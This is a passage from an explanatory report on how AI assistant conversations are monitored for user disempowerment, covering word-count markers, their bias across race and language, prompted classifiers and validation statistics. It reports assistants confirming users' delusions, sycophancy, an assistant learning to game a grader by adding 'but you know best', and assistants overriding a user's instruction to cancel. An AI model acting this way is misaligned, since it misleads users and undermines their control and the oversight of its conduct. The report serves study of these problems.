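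White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black participants' use of "I" did not vary with depression. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their rates varied about as much as White participants' rates, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why their use of "I" was unrelated to depression. The researchers also examined 23 groups of words about negative emotions that were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were associated with depression only among White participants. There was no significant racial difference for the other 18.

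Next, they trained models to predict depression scores from phrases, LIWC categories and topics together. The table shows the correlations between predicted and reported scores.

| Whose posts the model learned from | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The correlation of 0.392 means that the model accounted for about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores, while both models accounted for less than 2% of the variation in Black participants' scores. With about 434 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.392 and 0.132. Models that used a neural network's representation of the posts showed the same pattern. When trained on White participants, their correlations were 0.347 for White participants and 0.104 for Black participants.

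Training a model on Black participants' posts didn't correct the bias. That model did slightly better on White participants than on Black participants. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's word use, or that it may show in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. They also mention a possible cultural explanation: White Americans tend to see the self as independent, while Black Americans combine independent and interdependent views. The study didn't test these explanations. It also covered only Facebook posts, and 76% of the participants were women.

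The models left most of the variation in depression unexplained in both groups. NIH's summary of the study, *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions* (2024), describes them as performing well for White people, but they did so only in comparison with the other group.

### Writing in a second language

Many people write to assistants in a language they are still learning. One learner might write "Maybe I refuse?" because "maybe" is one of the first hedges she learned and she can't yet manage "I'd be inclined to refuse". Another might write "I want you correct my letter" because he hasn't learned how to soften a request in English. A program would score her as hesitant and him as self-assured, although they may be equally sure of themselves.

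Learners may also apologise for their English or add "I'm not sure I say this right". These remarks express real self-doubt, but about grammar rather than the decision about the rent. As a learner's English improves, she may stop apologising and find better ways to express uncertainty, so her scores would change even if her confidence in her own decisions did not. If she starts writing in her first language and pasting in a machine translation, some of the hedges will come from the translation software.

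No published study seems to have measured how much of people's hedging in messages to assistants reflects their language proficiency. Researchers could ask bilingual people to make similar requests in English and their other language, in random order, and to rate their confidence before each one. If people hedged more in English when equally confident, a provider could estimate how much of the difference to attribute to the language.

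### Language models as raters

Language models read whole messages, so a missing "yo" affects them less than it affects a word counter. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models identified posts that showed depression or suicidal thoughts, using eight collections of posts in six languages. The table gives F1 scores for models told to reason step by step. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1. Both of the larger models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

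| Posts | Best earlier method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, depression | None reported | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Thai, depression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Thai, suicidal thoughts | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese, suicidal thoughts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Arabic, suicidal thoughts | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
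| Arabic, depression | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Spanish, suicidal thoughts | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The larger models did well in every language, but the table can't be used to rank the languages. Claude scored 0.80 on one Thai collection and 0.95 on the other, almost as wide a gap as any between languages. The collections come from different sites, and experts labelled only some of them. The Arabic depression posts must also be fairly easy to classify, because a simple word-weighting method scored 0.95 on them.

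Raihan and colleagues then used a program to translate the posts into English and back, and tested the models on the result. They say the losses were larger for Spanish and Arabic, but in the step-by-step results, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections and Claude's by exactly 0.06. Translation errors are unlikely to lower scores by the same amount in Thai as in Portuguese, so these losses need an independent check.

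*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) shows that models can also rate the severity of symptoms, in this case among people at risk of schizophrenia. Given instructions in English and interviews mostly in Spanish or Korean, a model produced total scores that correlated at 0.54 with the true scores, which the researchers consider comparable to its performance in English. Korean speakers often drop "I" as well, so this result is more promising than the pronoun counts. However, none of these tests measured autonomy, and a long clinical interview gives a model much more information than a short request like "Reply to landlord."

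### Measurement invariance

A measure has measurement invariance if people with the same true level of what it measures get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a word rate y depends on a person's felt control θ like this:

y = a + bθ

Here *b* is how much the rate changes when felt control (θ) changes by one unit, and *a* is the rate when θ is zero. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in every group, though some comparisons need only one of them to be the same.

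| Question | Must be equal across groups | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do Romanian users feel less in control than Irish users? | *a* and *b* | Grammar or a dictionary's coverage looks like a difference in feeling |
| Did felt control fall further in Romania than in Ireland? | *b* | Equal falls in felt control produce unequal changes in wording |
| Does one cut-off identify equally troubled people in both groups? | *a* and *b* | The program flags one group too often and misses people in the other |

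The TED talks show how badly using one cut-off for all languages can fail. Suppose a provider flags any text in which more than 4.26% of the words are tentative, which is two standard deviations above the English average. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the provider would flag about 2% of the English talks and 55% of the Romanian versions of the same talks.

Dudău and Sava recommend standardising scores within each language by subtracting that language's average and dividing by its standard deviation. An English talk with 5.0% first-person singular words and a Romanian one with 2.3% then both score about 1. After this, a program could no longer identify a talk's language from its scores. But standardising gives every language an average of zero, so it would also erase any real difference between countries. A provider could still find out which Romanian users hedge more than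 other Romanians, but not whether Romanians as a whole have lost more autonomy than the Irish.

Standardising also doesn't correct for a difference in *b*. In the Facebook study, Black participants had a higher average rate of "I" and no detectable link between "I" and depression. If a provider knew its users' race, it could set a separate cut-off for each group and flag the same share of each, but the Black users it flagged would probably be no more depressed than those it didn't.

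## Monitoring assistants for signs of disempowerment

The largest studies of disempowerment so far use prompted classifiers instead of word counts. A prompted classifier is a language model that researchers instruct to rate a whole conversation against a written scale. It processes the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, so it can detect a false statement about the law that a count of Ines's pronouns would miss.

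### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from a week of consumer traffic on Claude in December 2025. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models process the conversations and researchers see only statistics and group summaries.

The work had four stages. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Second, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened. Third, Opus described what the user and the assistant did. Fourth, a program grouped similar descriptions and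 a language model summarised each group.

Three of the scales measure disempowerment potential. The other four measure "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Scale | Example from the moderate or severe levels | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
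| Value judgment distortion potential | "tell me if I'm a good person" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | Asking "what should I do" again and again | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | "you know better than me" | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | "I can't get through my day without you" | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

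A single phrase is seldom enough to determine a rating. For action distortion, the instructions describe a sequence in which the user asks what to do, the assistant answers, and the user accepts. The rating rises with more repetitions and higher stakes, and falls if the user argues back. The instructions for several scales also tell Opus not to treat writing style or politeness as automatic signs of a problem. Those for vulnerability add that typos and fragments may only mean the user is typing on a phone. Sharma and colleagues therefore ruled out much of what a word counter measures as evidence on its own.

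The four tenants illustrate this approach's strengths and weaknesses. Opus might give the confident tenant a high rating for reality distortion, because the assistant agreed with her false belief about the rent. But to notice the error, Opus would have to know the law better than the assistant did, and both are Claude models that could share the same mistake. The hesitant tenant's disagreement with the assistant would count in her favour. The tenant who lost a skill would probably get a low rating, because Opus is instructed not to consider whether users ought to develop their own skills.

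Experts are harder to classify. One example of moderate action distortion is a user who has the assistant write a work email, replies "Perfect, I'll send this," and soon asks for another. A retired lawyer who is able to write such emails herself, but would rather be in her garden, could send the same messages.

### How common the warning signs are

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Mild cases were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of disempowerment potential.

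About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Opus found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Opus found no case in which a user's value judgments had become inauthentic. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the instructions required the user to regret or disown the new value in the same conversation, which excludes users who hadn't yet noticed that their values had changed.

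Sharma and colleagues also applied the scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of those signs. It was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

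People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the rated ones may be unusual. This also affects the finding that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose within high-risk topics as well as overall, so a change in topics can't explain the whole increase. But as assistants make fewer basic mistakes, people may send fewer complaints about such mistakes, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

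### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings (Appendix B of their paper). Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

The second figure is the one in the main text. It counts ratings within one level of each other as agreement, which is lenient on a scale with only four levels. If the person used the four levels equally often, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would score 75%, because it would be off by more than one level only when the person chose "severe". A program that picked levels at random would score 62.5%. Opus did much better than either, with only 13 of its 350 ratings off by two levels or more.

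The 74% is more informative, but it needs a correction for agreement by chance. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters' choices were unrelated. If Opus and the person each used the four levels equally often, pₑ would be 0.25 and kappa about 0.66. If each rated 70% of cases "none" and split the rest evenly, pₑ would be 0.52 and kappa about 0.46. Sharma and colleagues report only the two percentages, without correcting for chance agreement.

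Related work shows why the correction matters. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two people labelled the same 100 cases of AI agents interrupting their users, and the classifier agreed with them 91% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.85. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a classifier built to spot manipulative tactics in conversation had a kappa below 0.11, barely better than chance. Disempowerment seems closer to manipulation than to interruptions. A second human rater would also have shown how often two people agree. If they agree only 75% of the time, Opus is already about as good as a person.

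The rarity of severe cases is a bigger problem. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first stage. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe, its mistakes could produce the whole figure. A check on 50 conversations can't rule that out, because a rater with a 1% error rate would get all 50 right about 60% of the time. The true share of errors is probably much lower than this worst case. The summaries describe users who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them and an assistant that answered "CONFIRMED". But a language model also wrote the summaries, and Sharma and colleagues say that some were not perfectly faithful to the conversations. They advise against treating the rates as precise.

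Some of the mistakes look like the ones a word counter would make. The authority scale is meant for users who place the assistant above themselves, but it also picked up users who made the assistant call *them* "Master". These were the second most common kind of case on that scale, even though under the instructions they should be rated "none".

The first stage also misses some real cases. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that would have been rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

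### What a single conversation can't show

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so their study can't show whether any user changed. A user who asks "what should I do?" twenty times in one evening may have been doing so for a year, or may be having an unusually bad week. The rise in the rated conversations doesn't show individual change either, because it compares different conversations from different months.

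Tracking people over time requires their whole chat history. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded such histories message by message. Some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. This pattern would be hard to find with only one rating per conversation. It doesn't show that the romantic messages kept people talking, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

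### Who leads the task

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) studied how much control people keep over the work they bring to an assistant. Anthropic ran the analysis on 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and shared aggregated results with the researchers. A language model rated each conversation on the five-level Human Agency Scale. At the lowest level, the AI does the task alone, and at the highest, it can't function without continuous human involvement.

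The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI worked alone or with minimal input in 18%. That share was 59% for conversations about creating presentations but only 5% for those about personal medical guidance.

That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the scale counts a conversation as led by the person if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Someone who asks about a rash has to describe it, so the AI needs her input even if she then does everything it tells her. Sharma and colleagues found that health was one of the topics with the most disempowerment potential, at roughly 5% of conversations. Both results can be right, because people can supply most of the information in a conversation and still defer to the AI on the decision.

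The checks on these ratings were also weak. For each feature, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. Because they used the same ten conversations to revise the instructions and to test them, the final 100% agreement is little evidence that the model would rate new conversations accurately. Even on ten new conversations, a rater that is right only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

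Next, they ran the ratings on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the labels were spread across the categories. This test would catch a rater that gave every conversation the same label, but a rater that chose labels at random would get the highest possible score. They acknowledge that they couldn't check any of the ratings of the Claude conversations, because they had no access to those conversations.

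The study also rated users' tone. It classed 81.5% of conversations as blunt, meaning terse, unsoftened commands, and only 0.4% as deferential, a label that covers apologies and heavy hedging. The tone of Ines's April message is therefore typical of how people write to Claude. Deference itself may be more common than 0.4%, because a user can defer completely in a blunt message such as "Use that."

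### How often a word-count alarm would be right

Suppose a provider counts words and flags users with worrying scores. No published study gives a correlation between any word count and disempowerment, so we can use the 0.13 that Edwards and Holtzman found between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns. This is generous, because depression is a different state and their data didn't come from prompts.

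A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a difference between two equally large groups of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.26

standard deviations. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution and the provider sets its cut-off so as to flag 5% of unaffected users. That puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above their average. Affected users score 0.26 higher on average, so the cut-off is only 1.385 above theirs, and 8.3% of them exceed it.

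If 1 in 1,000 users is affected, a million users include 1,000 affected people. The alarm flags 83 of them and misses 917. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 unaffected users, so only about 1 in 600 flagged users is affected, compared with 1 in 1,000 users picked at random.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumptions, for a million users | Affected users flagged | Unaffected users flagged | Flags that are right |
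|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 1 in 600 |
| Stricter cut-off, flagging 0.1% of unaffected users | 2 of 1,000 | 999 | 1 in 430 |
| Much better marker, with d = 2 | 639 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 1 in 79 |
| 8% of users affected | 6,640 of 80,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 8 |

A stricter cut-off hardly helps, because the marker is too weak for even extreme scores to be strong evidence. Even if a marker caught all 1,000 people, only 1 in 51 of its flags would be correct if it also flagged 5% of everyone else. The alarm is right most often where the problem is common, but random picks in the last row would be right 1 time in 12 or 13, so most of the improvement comes from monitoring where the problem is common.

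The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. Sharma and colleagues measured the share of conversations that are severe. The share of users who ever have a severe conversation could be much higher than that, or only slightly higher if a few people have most of them.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Having 600 flags for each correct one might be tolerable if the assistant just asks "Do you want my recommendation, or help thinking it through?", but it would not be if a member of staff reads the user's messages.

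### The best case for word counts

Word counts are more useful for comparing groups. If a company gave an update to 100,000 randomly chosen users and kept another 100,000 on the old version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.013 standard deviations in the average rate of a word. Suppose the update lowered users' autonomy by 0.2 standard deviations, and the word's rate changed by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of autonomy. The average rate would then be expected to shift by 0.02 standard deviations, which is large enough to detect, even though the word would be nearly useless for measuring any one user's autonomy.

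Counting words also takes very little computation. It can run on the user's own phone, which could send the company only two numbers, the count of the tracked words and the total word count. No person or language model would have to read the messages.

Another advantage of a word count is that anyone can see which words raised a score, and the same message will get the same score in five years. A prompted classifier may rate the same messages differently after the company replaces the underlying model, and researchers could mistake this for a change in users. Running a fixed word count alongside the classifier would help them notice when only its ratings had changed.

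All this supports using word counts to decide where to look more closely. If hedging fell in the half with the update, the company could have people and a language model examine a sample of conversations from each half, since the count alone couldn't show why the wording had changed. An unchanged average wouldn't rule out a problem, because opposite changes in different users can cancel out.

### Training an assistant to raise the score

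A company that tracks a measure of users' autonomy will be tempted to raise the score. Suppose it trains its assistant to get users to write more "agentic" messages, with more "I" and active verbs and fewer hedges. The training would reward anything that produces this wording, and some ways of producing it are much easier than making people more autonomous.

For example, the assistant might recommend that Ines refuse the rent increase. Before the training, she replies, "OK, refuse." Afterwards, the assistant ends its advice with "Tell me what you've decided," and she replies, "I've decided to refuse." Her second reply would score better, but she followed the same recommendation both times. The request might help her by making her stop and think, but the score doesn't measure this, because it would rise either way.

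Penalising users' hedges in training could do harm. An assistant can stop people from writing "maybe" by confidently telling them they are right, so the training could produce more users like the confident tenant.

Prompted classifiers have the same weakness. In another part of their study, Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade assistants' responses. The model sometimes gave different grades to two responses with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained against that grader might learn to add the phrase and keep telling users what to do.

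Training on users' approval isn't a safe alternative, because people gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores responses during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of such answers, so the model was less biased than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect users.

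It is better to target what the assistant does than how the user writes. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier checks whether Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged, and praises ideas only as much as they deserve. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In the same research, Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy on that topic as Opus 4.6. The rate also improved on other topics, which suggests that what the model learned generalized beyond the cases it trained on. The improvement would still be worth confirming with a measure not used in training, such as whether users notice when the assistant is wrong.

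### The cost of profiling users

Researchers can answer some questions only by following people over time, and Anthropic's summary suggests studying disempowerment in individual users. But this means keeping a record of how each person's self-doubt, distress or deference seems to change, and most people asking for help with a letter haven't agreed to a psychological assessment. If a marker works differently for different groups, the provider might also want to know users' race or first language to correct for the difference.

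A list of the people who defer most readily to an assistant would also be useful to anyone who wants to sell them something. Because most flags would be wrong, the monitoring would record many people as having a problem they don't have.

A profile can directly reduce the user's control if the assistant acts on it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that prioritized their picture of a user, built from earlier exchanges, over the user's current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, when the decision was to cancel an arrangement, one version of the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of people sent that letter, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. An assistant that had labelled Ines as easily led might likewise soften her refusal for her own good.

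Users could run the monitor themselves instead. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that runs alongside a chat and warns the user about manipulative tactics. Its designers considered only models that anyone can download, so that the tool could run independently of the chatbot's provider. In their experiment, the tool's judgment of whether a message was manipulative matched the script for roughly 80% of the assistant's 28 messages, which means five or six mistakes per person. A tool like this would let Ines see and delete her own results, but it would protect only people who chose to install it.

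### A study that could validate a monitor

Before anyone relies on a monitor, researchers should check whether its scores change when people's autonomy does. They could recruit people who are about to start using an assistant and record their messages from the first session. Zhu and colleagues found that people's phrasing habits form early and then settle, so a study of experienced users could miss most of the change.

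The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups for three months:

- no assistant
- an ordinary assistant
- an assistant that asks for the user's own view before it gives advice
- an assistant that gives one recommendation and a finished draft

The last two should differ in how much they leave the user to decide, and a good monitor ought to detect that difference. The decisions would have to be real but minor, because it would be wrong to risk serious harm to test a marker.

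Every two weeks, everyone would fill in short scales for felt autonomy and for self-efficacy without the assistant. Beacock and colleagues call for studying both the agency people perceive and its material effects, so participants would also do some tasks without the assistant, one for each part of situational disempowerment:

- For beliefs, they would answer factual questions about something they had discussed with the assistant, and say how sure they were.
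- For values, they would rank their priorities at the start, and later say whether they still stood by a decision after seeing how the assistant had presented the options.
- For actions, they would write down what they wanted to do, and the researchers would compare this with the letter they sent. Yang calls a match between the two "faithful enactment".

The researchers would choose the markers and the expected direction of each before collecting any data. If they instead tested a hundred categories, about five would pass the usual 5% test by chance. A short list of markers might include I-talk, tentative words, passives that leave out the user, and how much each request leaves to the assistant. The researchers would also fix in advance the version of the dictionary and the rule for removing pasted text.

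Researchers would have to repeat the study in several languages, including at least one that drops pronouns, such as Japanese. To distinguish a correlation of 0.10 in English from zero in Japanese with 80% power, they would need about 1,560 people in each language, twice as many as they would need to detect the correlation in English alone.

Any prompted classifier in the study would need to be validated better than such classifiers have been so far. At least two people should rate the same conversations in each language, including both a random sample and the severe cases, and the researchers should report kappa for each scale. Participants could also review their own conversations and mark where they gave in to the assistant and where they agreed with it.

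The researchers should then compare the word counts with a simpler measure, in which the assistant occasionally asks users, "Could you have done this without me?" If word counts add no information beyond the answers, there is little reason to collect them. For monitoring individuals, the researchers could require changes in a marker to correlate at least 0.70 with changes in autonomy, the standard COSMIN uses for questionnaires. For comparing groups, it might be enough for the marker to put the four groups in the right order, and to do so again with new people.

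Even this study would provide little evidence about the worst cases. If 1 in 1,000 people is severely affected, a trial with 3,000 participants would include about three of them. Researchers would have to find such people separately, as researchers studying delusional spirals have done, and compare their histories with those of similar users who were not harmed.
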